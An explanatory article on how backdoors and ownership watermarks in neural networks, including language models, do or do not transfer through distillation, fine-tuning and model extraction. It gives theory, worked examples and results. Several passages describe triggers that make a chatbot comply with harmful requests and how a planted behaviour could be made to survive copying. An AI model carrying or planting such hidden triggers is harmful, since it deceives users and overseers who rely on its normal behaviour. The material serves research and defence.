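# Backdoors and watermarks built to survive distillation and model extraction

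## What are a backdoor, a watermark and a copied model?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a few pixels in the corner of a photograph, a word, a combination of words or a whole topic. The model works normally on other inputs, but the trigger may make an image classifier give a wrong label or a chatbot answer a request that it would otherwise refuse.

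Developers often build new models from old ones. They fine-tune published models, train small models to imitate large ones, and sometimes steal a model by sending it many queries. A backdoor in the old model may carry over to the new one, but it usually disappears when the new model learns only by imitation. Some attackers design backdoors to survive so that they can reach more victims. Model owners also use such backdoors to leave a hidden signature, called a watermark, in any copy a thief makes.

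### What counts as a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives an early example of a network with a backdoor. The network reads street signs correctly, except that it classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The attacker poisons the training data by adding examples that contain the trigger (here, the sticker) and a label of the attacker's choice. A buyer who measures the finished network's accuracy on held-out photographs won't detect the backdoor, because none of those photographs shows the sticker.

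For classifiers there is an exact definition, which Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, wrote down. A backdoor is a pair: a set $T$ of inputs, the trigger set, and a function $T_L$ that assigns a wrong label to each of them. If $f(x)$ is the correct label and $M(x)$ the model's output, then $M$ has the backdoor when, for some small error rate $\varepsilon$,

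$$\Pr_{x\notin T}[M(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\in T}[M(x)\neq T_L(x)]\le\varepsilon .$$

A backdoored model answers correctly on nearly all inputs outside the trigger set and reliably gives the chosen kind of wrong answer on inputs inside it. Text generators need a looser definition because a prompt has many acceptable answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor using a harmful prompt and the set of all responses that would fulfil it. The model has a backdoor if its response is likely to fall in that set when the prompt contains the trigger, and unlikely to otherwise.

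### Attack success, false triggers and the gap between them

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call ASR minus FTR the conditional gap. They compute it on paired inputs, the same request with and without the trigger, so that differences between requests are not mistaken for an effect of the trigger.

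Suppose a backdoor is planted to make a model comply with harmful prompts that contain a trigger. A tester takes 200 harmful prompts, writes a second version of each that contains the trigger, and tries both versions on two student models, A and B.

| | Complies with trigger | Complies without trigger | ASR | FTR | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 120 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
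| Student B | 130 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

Student B has the higher ASR, but the trigger barely changes it. Perhaps training weakened the model's refusals in general, so that it now complies with most harmful requests with or without the trigger. That is a safety problem, but it isn't evidence that a backdoor transferred. Even the three-point difference may be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size is about five points.

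Readers need both ASR and FTR to judge a backdoor, because the gap between them can hide a high FTR. An ASR of 90% with an FTR of 40% gives the same 50-point gap as an ASR of 50% with an FTR of zero, but a user would soon notice the first model behaving oddly. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a successful backdoor to be both effective (high ASR) and stealthy (low FTR). The names vary between papers. Luo and colleagues, for instance, call ASR "Trigger ASR" and FTR "Clean ASR".

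The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the behaviour appearing. If an attacker has taught a teacher one fixed sentence of refusal, the simplest test searches each output for that sentence. A student may inherit the refusal but word it differently, and the test then counts the attack as failed, so a low ASR from an exact-match test is weak evidence that a student has no backdoor. For this reason, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) uses a second language model to judge whether a response is a refusal.

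### Routes from one model to another

The most direct way to copy a model is to copy its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. A developer downloads a published model and trains it further on data for a new purpose, often after replacing the last layers. This is called fine-tuning, or transfer learning when the task changes. The download includes whatever part of the network recognises the trigger, so whether the backdoor or watermark survives depends on how much of that part the further training destroys.

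On the other routes, the maker trains a separate network to imitate the old model's outputs. The result is a copy, whether or not the owner gave permission. The standard method is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form.

Their starting point is that a classifier's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a car has a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the teacher generalises. A student that sees only the label "car" never learns this. So the student trains on the teacher's full list of probabilities, its soft targets. To produce them, a network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit,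 and then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With teacher logits $v_i$ and a temperature $T$ (a plain number here, unrelated to the trigger set above), the soft targets are

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}} .$$

At the normal setting, $T=1$, logits of 6, 2 and 0 for car, truck and carrot give probabilities of about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. Truck is about seven times as likely as carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. At $T=4$, the same logits give 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

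The student, with logits $z_i$ and probabilities $q_i$, uses the same temperature while it trains and returns to $T=1$ afterwards. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is a weighted average of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big)+(1-\alpha)\Big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big).$$

The sum in the first term is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is smallest when their probabilities agree. The second term rewards the student for predicting the correct label $y$, when it is known. Hinton and colleagues found that this term should usually have a much lower weight than the first. Without the factor $T^2$, the gradient of the soft term with respect to each student logit is $(q_i-p_i)/T$. Raising the temperature also shrinks $q_i-p_i$ roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so the gradient falls roughly as $1/T^2$. Multiplying by $T^2$ restores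 the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, after subtracting the mean from each set. At lower temperatures, classes that the teacher rates as very unlikely have little effect.

A language model makes this kind of choice at every step, and the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. Logit distillation applies the soft-target loss at each position in a text. Whoever trains the student needs the teacher's probabilities, and in the simplest set-up the two models must also share a vocabulary.

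Sequence distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of its probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a translation model to match its teacher's distribution over whole sentences. The exact loss sums over every possible sentence, which is infeasible to compute, so they replaced the distribution with a single output. The teacher translates each training sentence $s$, a search procedure keeps a high-scoring translation $\hat{y}$, and the student trains on it as if a human had written it, with the loss $-\log p(\hat{y}\mid s)$. People distil chatbots in much the same way, using responses sampled from the teacher. The equivalent for a classifier is training on hard labels, which give only the teacher's top choice.

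The survey *KD4MT* (2026) lists "soft" distillation as a name for matching the teacher's probabilities and "hard" distillation as a name for training on the teacher's text. It also lists "online" for the first, because the teacher computes its targets during the student's training, and "offline" for the second, because the teacher computes them beforehand. "Online" distillation in this sense is different from on-policy distillation, though the names are easy to confuse.

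In on-policy distillation the student writes the text. Ordinary distillation trains a student on fixed, well-formed texts, and in use the student has to continue from its own earlier words, mistakes included; Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the method as an answer to that mismatch. The student receives a prompt $x$ and generates a response $y$. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, then reads that response and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ towards the teacher's $\pi_T$ at those positions:

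$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\right].$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the response up to position $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_i a_i\log(a_i/b_i)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The order of the two arguments matters. Minimising Hinton's cross-entropy is the same as minimising the divergence with the teacher first, which weights each log ratio by the teacher's probability. The on-policy loss usually puts the student first, and researchers call this reverse KL. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens and the teacher gives one of them 30% while the student gives it 0.1%, the divergence is about 1.46 with the teacher first and about 0.35 with the student first. Nearly all of the 0.35 comes from the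 other token, to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does.

Computing the full sum at every position takes a lot of computation, and Luo and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. One uses only the token that the student wrote, and the other uses the $k$ tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Either way, a token that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student gets hardly any direct feedback, so it is far from obvious in advance that a student could learn a planted response this way.

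Model extraction is copying a model without its owner's consent. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, define the attacker as someone who can send inputs to a model through a paid online service and see its outputs, but knows neither its weights nor its training data. The attacker can copy very simple models with school algebra. A logistic regression returns the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, and the logarithm of the odds is $w\cdot x+\beta$. Querying $d+1$ random inputs of $d$ dimensions therefore gives the attacker $d+1$ linear equations, which can be solved for the $d+1$ unknowns in $w$ and $\beta$. To copy a neural network, the attacker typically collects unlabelled inputs, has the victim model label them and trains a substitute on the result. This is technically distillation, with soft targets if the service returns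 probabilities and hard labels if it returns only its top choice.

Tramèr and colleagues measure how often a copied model disagrees with the original, both on a test set that resembles the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Neither measurement would show whether the copy has the original's backdoor, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger and random ones almost never will. A copy can therefore agree with the original on every input tested, whether or not it has the planted behaviour.

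### A backdoor that the owner plants

A backdoor doesn't have to be malicious, and Adi and colleagues used one as a watermark. The owner picks a set of inputs, in this case 100 abstract pictures, gives each a random label such as "automobile", and trains the model on these pairs along with the normal data. To test a suspicious model later, the owner queries it with the pictures. A model unrelated to the original would match the random labels only by chance. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of watermarking as backdoor insertion "used for good by the defender".

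Anybody can take a stranger's model, note its answers to some odd pictures and claim to have planted them. To prevent such false claims, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish cryptographic commitments to the pictures and labels in advance. A commitment hides its contents until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change them. The owner later opens the commitments for a judge, who confirms that the labels are wrong for the pictures and checks that the suspect model outputs nearly all of these wrong labels.

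An owner often needs much less than that. With ten classes and random labels, an unrelated model will match about 10 of the 100 pictures by luck, and the chance of 30 or more matches is below one in a million. A backdoor that fires on 30% of triggered inputs is therefore excellent evidence of copying, even though most attackers would find that rate too low. For a fair comparison, the owner looks at how often unrelated models give the planted answers, whereas the user of a chatbot looks at the FTR.

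Adi and colleagues require that nobody can remove the watermark without knowing the trigger set, but only for adversaries with less time than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. This guarantee doesn't cover model extraction, in which a thief trains a new model from scratch with the victim's answers as labels. Jia and colleagues try to cover that case through entanglement, which means making the model use the same internal features for triggered inputs as for ordinary ones.

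### Who needs to know whether a backdoor transfers

Three parties have a stake in this, and they want different things. The first is a user who distils a teacher model from an untrusted source. De Muri and colleagues imagine a user who downloads a capable model from a public platform and trains a smaller one from it on a well-known dataset. This user controls the data and the method, and hopes that any backdoor in the teacher won't transfer to the smaller model. Inspecting the data may not show whether it will, because a teacher's trait can transfer through training data unrelated to that trait. This is called subliminal learning, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) examines it for backdoors.

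A model's owner hopes the planted behaviour will carry over to every stolen copy, even when the thief knows that a watermark exists and avoids any query that might trigger it. The owner chooses what to plant but can't control how the thief trains the copy.

The third party is an inspector, who copies a model to understand it. Large networks are hard to examine, and the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) treats distillation broadly, as the transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. For an inspector, a convenient model can be one that a person can read, such as a small decision tree fitted to give the same answers as the network. This readable copy is called a surrogate. If the surrogate loses the backdoor, that would protect someone who uses the copy, but it misleads the inspector, who sees only harmless rules and passes an original network that is still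 dangerous.

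## Why does a copy usually lose a backdoor, and what could make it keep one?

A copy usually doesn't learn the backdoor because the ordinary data it is trained on rarely contain the trigger. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) bases a defence on this, treating a backdoor as abnormal behaviour forced into the teacher that distillation on clean samples should "smooth" out. Standard backdoors in language models do mostly disappear during distillation. De Muri and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of about 20% in teachers and below 6% in students.

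There are two rival explanations for why some backdoors survive copying. The trigger, or parts of it, may occur often enough in the copy's training data for the copy to learn the planted response directly. Or the original model may process triggered inputs with the same features as ordinary ones, so a copy that learns the ordinary task also learns the planted behaviour.

### A watermark lost in a two-input network

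Jia and colleagues constructed a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and on ordinary data each is a random number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if $x_1+x_2>1$ and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: the network should also answer 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, a value that never occurs in ordinary data. These weights do both jobs:

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+2-1\big).$$

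Here $R(a)=\max(0,a)$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the score in the brackets to a number between 0 and 1, and a positive score counts as the answer 1.

On ordinary inputs, every ReLU's input is positive, so the score is $x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+1=x_1+x_2-1$, which is the right rule. At $x_2=-1$, the second ReLU gives 0 and the third gives $R(1)=1$. The score is then $x_1+0-1+1=x_1$, which is positive, so the network answers 1 as the owner intended.

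A thief now queries this network on ordinary inputs and trains a copy on the answers. Jia and colleagues give the result:

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(0.96R(x_1)+0.54R(x_2)+0.54R(x_2)-1\big).$$

For ordinary inputs the copy's score is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, close to the original's. Comparing the two boundary lines shows that the networks give the same answer on about 97% of ordinary inputs. At $x_2=-1$, however, both of the copy's $x_2$ terms are zero, and the score is $0.96x_1-1$. Even at $x_1=1$ it reaches only $-0.04$, so the copy answers 0 and the watermark is gone. (The simplified form without ReLUs would give $-1.12$ here, but it holds only when neither input is negative.)

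More queries of the same kind would not have helped. Consider all networks with the score

$$R(x_1)+a\,R(x_2)+(1-a)\,R(x_2+2)-2(1-a)-1.$$

For any $a$, this equals $x_1+x_2-1$ on every ordinary input and $x_1-2+a$ at $x_2=-1$. The owner's network has $a=2$, which gives $x_1$ at $x_2=-1$ and therefore the watermark. A network with $a=1$ gives $x_1-1$ there, which is never positive for ordinary values of $x_1$. Ordinary answers contain no information about $a$, so the copy's value of $a$ depends on its starting weights and the training algorithm.

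The watermark disappears even though it uses a neuron that ordinary inputs also use. The unit $R(x_2+2)$ contributes to every ordinary answer, and Jia and colleagues chose the weights to show that sharing a neuron is not enough. For the watermark to survive, the ordinary answers would have to depend on the particular weights that produce the watermark.

### Separate neurons for digits and watermarks

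Trained networks tend to separate the two tasks more than this hand-built one does. Jia and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They watermarked it by adding a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to the corner of some images and changing the labels of those images. When they recorded how often each neuron was active, they found that ordinary and watermarked digits activated different neurons. The watermarked digits activated fewer, probably because detecting a white square is easier than reading a digit. A deeper network gave the same result. They conclude that such a model is roughly two sub-models, one for the task and one for the watermark.

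A thief who queries only ordinary digits gets answers almost entirely from the first of these. A convolutional network with a standard watermark gave the planted label to 99.98% of watermarked digits. A copy trained on that network's answers to ordinary digits gave the planted label to 0.31%, after subtracting the rate for a model without the watermark. The copy's accuracy on ordinary digits was 98.79%, compared with 99.03% for the original network.

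The separation can also be described in terms of gradients, the directions in which changing a model's weights changes its loss fastest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied 14 attacks to understand why existing defences often fail on some of them. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks, meaning that the gradient of the backdoor task is at right angles to the gradient of the ordinary task. When that holds, a small training step on the ordinary task leaves the backdoor's loss almost unchanged. Ordinary training therefore does little to erase the backdoor when a developer fine-tunes a copy of the weights, and little to create it when the developer trains a new model by imitation.

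The split is less clear in language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model switch to another language. The trigger's representation forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. The attention heads involved (the components that carry information from one word to another) overlap substantially with the heads that process which language a text is in, so the backdoor seems to reuse components the model already had.

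*LLM Forensics* (2026) analyses such a backdoor further with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activity into many simpler features. Some features detect the trigger, but intervening on them has no useful effect on the output. Others, in the main stream of activity that runs through all the layers, control the behaviour. Removing selected ones suppresses the triggered language switch, and activating them makes the model answer a clean prompt in the other language. A student can learn the output half of this backdoor, writing French, from ordinary text, but that text does little to teach it to connect the trigger with French. Evidence that a backdoor shares components with normal processing therefore doesn't show whether a student will inherit it, just as the shared neuron in the two-input network did not preserve the watermark.

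### How little average agreement guarantees

People usually judge a copy by how often it agrees with the original. Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs contains the trigger, and the copy disagrees with the original on a share $e$ of all inputs. If $d_T$ is the disagreement rate on triggered inputs and $d_O$ the rate on the others, then

$$e=p\,d_T+(1-p)\,d_O\ \ge\ p\,d_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_T\le\min\left(1,\frac{e}{p}\right).$$

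If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the copy agrees with the original 99% of the time, $e/p$ is 100. Because this is above 1, the bound allows the copy to disagree on every triggered input. To guarantee at most 10% disagreement on triggered inputs, $e$ must be no more than one in 100,000, or 99.999% overall agreement. If a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, 99% overall agreement is enough for the same guarantee.

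Even if a tester finds no disagreement, random testing takes about 300,000 inputs to establish with 95% confidence that the agreement rate is above 99.999%. About 30 of those inputs would contain the trigger, so a tester who knew the trigger could get roughly the same assurance about the backdoor from 30 triggered inputs alone.

The same argument applies to the losses used in distillation. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so if its average over all inputs is $e$, its average over triggered inputs can be as high as $e/p$, with no cap this time. The training loss can therefore be almost zero even when there is a large mismatch on a rare trigger.

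This bound is only an upper limit. It shows that a copy can lose the backdoor, but the copy could also match the original model as closely on triggered inputs as on others. The outcome depends on how training on ordinary inputs changes the copy's answers on inputs it has not seen.

### Trigger frequency against shared features in a linear student

The two explanations make different predictions for the simplest possible student. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers, and real networks differ from it in ways described later.

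Let a model's output be a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the features $x$ of its input. The teacher has weights $w_*$. The student starts from weights $w_0$ and minimises half the average squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\Sigma\,(w-w_*),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

where $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Now take a direction $v$ of length 1 that is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, so that learning along $v$ doesn't mix with learning along other directions. Its eigenvalue $\lambda=\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot x)^2]$ is the second moment of the data along $v$, the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. Solving the equation gives

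$$v\cdot(w(t)-w_0)=\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\;v\cdot(w_*-w_0).$$

After time $t$, the student's weights along a given direction have moved a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the way from their starting values to the teacher's, where $\lambda$ measures how much the data vary along that direction. The student therefore learns quickly along directions in which the data vary a lot, slowly along those in which they vary little, and not at all where $\lambda=0$.

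Suppose the trigger is three words that must all appear in a prompt, and each word independently appears in 10% of ordinary prompts. All three then appear together in one prompt in 1,000. Two teachers give the full planted response to the full trigger but compute it differently. An additive teacher adds a third of the response for each word present. A conjunctive teacher has a separate feature that is active only when all three words are present.

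For the additive teacher, the relevant direction is the sum of the three words. With $x_i=1$ when word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise,

$$\lambda=\tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2\big]=\tfrac13\,(3\times0.1+6\times0.01)=0.12 .$$

For the conjunctive teacher, the separate feature equals 1 in one prompt in 1,000, so $\lambda=0.001$ if that feature is considered alone. At $t=10$, the student has learned $1-e^{-1.2}$, or about 70%, of the additive teacher's response, but only $1-e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%, of the conjunctive teacher's. It would need 120 times as much training to learn 70% of the conjunctive teacher's response.

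Considering the separate feature in isolation is a simplification, because it never occurs without the three words. If the student learns both kinds of feature at once, the single words take on some of the planted response, and the student's response to the full trigger rises from 1% to about 3%, but the contrast between the teachers remains.

Both students saw the same prompts, so neither trigger frequency nor component frequency can explain the difference. Changing the data separates the explanations further:

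| Ordinary prompts | Full trigger occurs in | Acquired from additive teacher | Acquired from conjunctive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in 10%, independently | 0.1% | 70% | 1% |
| Each word in 20%, independently | 0.8% | 94% | 8% |
| Each word in 10%, never two together | 0% | 63% | 0% |

All values are for $t=10$, with the separate feature in isolation. In the last row, the student never sees the full trigger but still learns most of the additive teacher's response to it, while a student of the conjunctive teacher learns none of its teacher's response from the same data. Doubling the component frequency helps the conjunctive teacher's backdoor a little, but only because the full trigger then appears eight times as often.

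In the linear student, a backdoor transfers to the extent that ordinary data activate the features through which the teacher responds to the trigger. Trigger frequency matters because the trigger is one way to activate those features. If a tenth of the prompts contained the whole trigger, $\lambda$ for the conjunctive teacher's feature would be 0.1 and the student would acquire 63% of the backdoor. How often single components of the trigger appear matters only when the teacher responds partly to single components.

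That partial response is a drawback for the attacker, because the additive teacher gives a third of the planted response on a prompt with just one of the words. This may not raise the FTR, since the output of a classifier or chatbot changes only when the planted answer becomes more likely than the normal one. A student can still learn from a response too weak to change the visible answer if it trains on the teacher's probabilities, but not if it receives only the top choice.

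Mansurov and colleagues reach a related conclusion from experiments with language models, in which they compared refusal backdoors with knowledge that teachers had memorised from benchmark tests. The benchmark knowledge passed to students through all four kinds of distillation they tried, even when the training text was only sequences of numbers, while the backdoors behaved very differently. They argue that the structure of the teacher's property, not the data the student sees, determines what transfers. The linear student supports the claim about structure more than the claim about data. Changing either the dataset or the feature can change the result, because $\lambda$ measures how strongly a particular dataset activates a particular feature.

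### What the data leave uncovered

The extreme case $\lambda=0$ has a well-developed theory. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analysed a linear classifier that learns from a linear teacher's probabilities by minimising cross-entropy. This is closer to ordinary distillation than squared error is. Let the student start from zero and train until it converges on $n$ examples with $d$ features each. If $n<d$, its final weights are

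$$\hat w=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_* ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. This is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data, meaning all the directions that can be formed by combining training inputs. Every gradient step is a combination of training inputs, so the student never moves outside that span and learns nothing there about the teacher.

With $n\ge d$ the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so it would copy any backdoor in them, even if no training example contained the trigger. This requires inputs that vary in every direction, which real data often don't. The corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so a linear student would learn nothing about the weights that respond to a white square there, however many digits it trained on. Phuong and Lampert prove a similar result for linear networks with several layers, where the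 student ends close to the same projection if its starting weights are small enough.

A student that doesn't start from zero keeps part of its past. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the general form:

$$\hat w=w_0+P_X(w_*-w_0),$$

where $P_X$ is the projection onto the data span. Along uncovered directions the student simply keeps its starting weights. A student that began as a copy of the backdoored teacher would therefore keep the backdoor there, and one that began clean would stay clean. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call this set of directions a "frozen subspace". They also show that it exists in a network with a hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. When such a network has more hidden units than training examples, the surplus directions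 in the hidden layer never change.

Advani and Saxe also allow for noise in the teacher's answers. In their solution, the error this noise leaves in a direction after long training grows as $1/\lambda$. A rarely activated feature has a small but non-zero $\lambda$, so it is easily obscured by noise as well as slow to learn. By analogy, a student that trains on one randomly sampled response per prompt should have more trouble learning a rare backdoor than one that receives the teacher's exact probabilities.

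The student's size can also matter. Dang and colleagues model a small student as one whose weights must stay within a limited set of directions, and show that it learns only the part of the data's information that lies in that set. In this model, no amount of training on any data would transfer a trigger feature that lies outside the set. They also trained language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, choosing for each problem the solution that was most or least likely under the student before training. After five passes through the data, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6% on the MATH benchmark with the likely solutions and 44.4% with the unlikely ones. A 7-billion-parameter student scored higher with the likely solutions after one pass (78.8% to 71.8%), but slightly higher with the unlikely ones after five (80.1% to 79.0%).

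A clean student is very unlikely to give a planted response, so these results suggest that larger students and longer training make backdoors easier to inherit. However, the experiment didn't involve a planted backdoor, and unlikely solutions differ from planted responses in many other ways.

### When the features are the model's own gradients

A neural network isn't a weighted sum of its input pixels or words. But for small changes to its weights, it behaves like a weighted sum of something else. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output with weights $\theta$, and the weights move from $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta$, then

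$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta .$$

This is linear in $\Delta$. The features of an input $x$ are now the entries of the gradient $g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, each of which measures how much the output on $x$ changes when one weight changes slightly.

Suppose a teacher and a student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and planting the backdoor moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. This changes the teacher's output on a triggered input $x_t$ by $g(x_t)\cdot\Delta_T$, where $g(x_t)$ is the trigger's gradient. A student that fully fits the teacher on ordinary inputs acquires $(P\,g(x_t))\cdot\Delta_T$, where $P$ projects onto the span of the gradients on those inputs. The student inherits the whole change if the trigger's gradient lies entirely within that span, and none of it if the gradient is at right angles to the span. For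 small weight changes, this defines entanglement precisely and explains why two inputs that look nothing alike can be linked if they depend on the same weights in similar ways.

It also explains why shared starting weights should matter. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so $\Delta_T$ no longer describes a change in the student's own features. The student can still match the teacher on ordinary inputs, but its response to the trigger need not match the teacher's.

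Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work out this mechanism for subliminal learning and test it on MNIST. Their network has a hidden layer and two sets of outputs, ten for the digits and some auxiliary "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student never sees a digit and learns only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. For the idealised case in which each model takes one training step from the same starting weights, the change in the student's digit scores $z$ on an image $x_o$ after training on a noise input $x_u$ is

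$$\Delta z(x_o)\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^\top\,\nabla_z\ell_T,\qquad M=W_z\,K(x_o,x_u)\,W_h^\top .$$

The two $\eta$s are learning rates, $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights of the two output layers, and $\nabla_z\ell_T$ is the gradient of the teacher's classification loss. The matrix $K(x_o,x_u)$ measures how much the hidden features on the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and nothing transfers if it is zero. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ never turns a vector by more than a right angle, so to this approximation the student's step cannot go against what the teacher learned.

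The experiment closely matches the theory. The student classified 75.16% of digits correctly with shared starting weights but 9.52% with different ones, which is about chance for ten digits. The change has to pass through the hidden layer. Accuracy was 73.11% when Li and colleagues trained only the hidden layer, but 8.37% when they trained only the ghost output layer, the same as with no distillation.

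The choice of training inputs also affected transfer as the linear student predicts. Training on random noise, which varies in every direction, transferred more than training on real MNIST images, and training on constant images transferred little or nothing. Li and colleagues then gave a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a preference for cats and trained students on its responses to different kinds of prompt. The students named the cat as their favourite animal in 90.8% of responses after training on answers to random-number prompts, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, against 3.2% without the preference. Broad coverage explains why medical questions transferred the preference least, but it doesn't obviously explain why gibberish, which is at least as varied as numbers, transferred it less than numbers did.

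This result did not involve a trigger, but we can apply it to a backdoor by taking $x_o$ to be a triggered input and $x_u$ an ordinary one. A large $K$ would then let ordinary training inputs transmit the planted response, so a watermark designer could try to increase $K$. Jia and colleagues add an entangling loss to their watermark for a similar purpose, but it acts on the model's internal representations rather than on gradients.

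### Where real networks depart from the linear student

The approximation holds for small changes, but the many steps of training add up to a large one. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original theorem about shared starting weights is local. If the teacher's outputs reveal how the teacher has moved, the theorem guarantees that the student's first update points partly in the teacher's direction, but it doesn't cover later updates. Moving the teacher further from the common start strengthens the signal at first. Beyond some point, the student can match the visible outputs by moving in directions unrelated to the hidden behaviour, and transfer falls again.

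The alignment does seem to last in the MNIST experiment. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the gradients through training and found that the student's updates stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the hidden trait. To explain this, Li and colleagues split their formula over many steps into the $MM^\top$ term, which always pushes the same way, and terms for drifting features and for interference from other examples. They argue that the drift and interference average out. This is a plausible explanation of the experiment, but it assumes that the drift and interference are random noise with an average of zero, which need not be true of a model that an attacker has designed.

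Unlike the linear student, whose features are fixed from the start, networks also change their features as they learn. A student may start with no feature that responds to three words together and build one from features for the single words. Advani and Saxe note that in linear networks with several layers, the directions are no longer learned independently, so progress along one affects how fast the others are learned. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, which can speed up learning of rare features well beyond the rate $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

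The clearest departure concerns starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small language models a preference for an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained student models on the filtered sequences. They used two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions that differ only in their starting weights or only in their training data. The Pythia versions with different data were trained on the same texts in a different order, while the OLMo versions were trained on different collections of texts. Across many training settings, they counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

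| Teacher and student share | Pythia: runs above every control | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs above every control | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

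Transfer is by far the strongest between identical models, which fits the gradient account. But it also occurs between models with different starting weights, which it did not on MNIST. Among Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data orders, 5,010 runs exceeded every control, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. The gains are small, and the table gives medians only for the runs that succeeded, so a typical student in the lower rows acquired less than the medians suggest.

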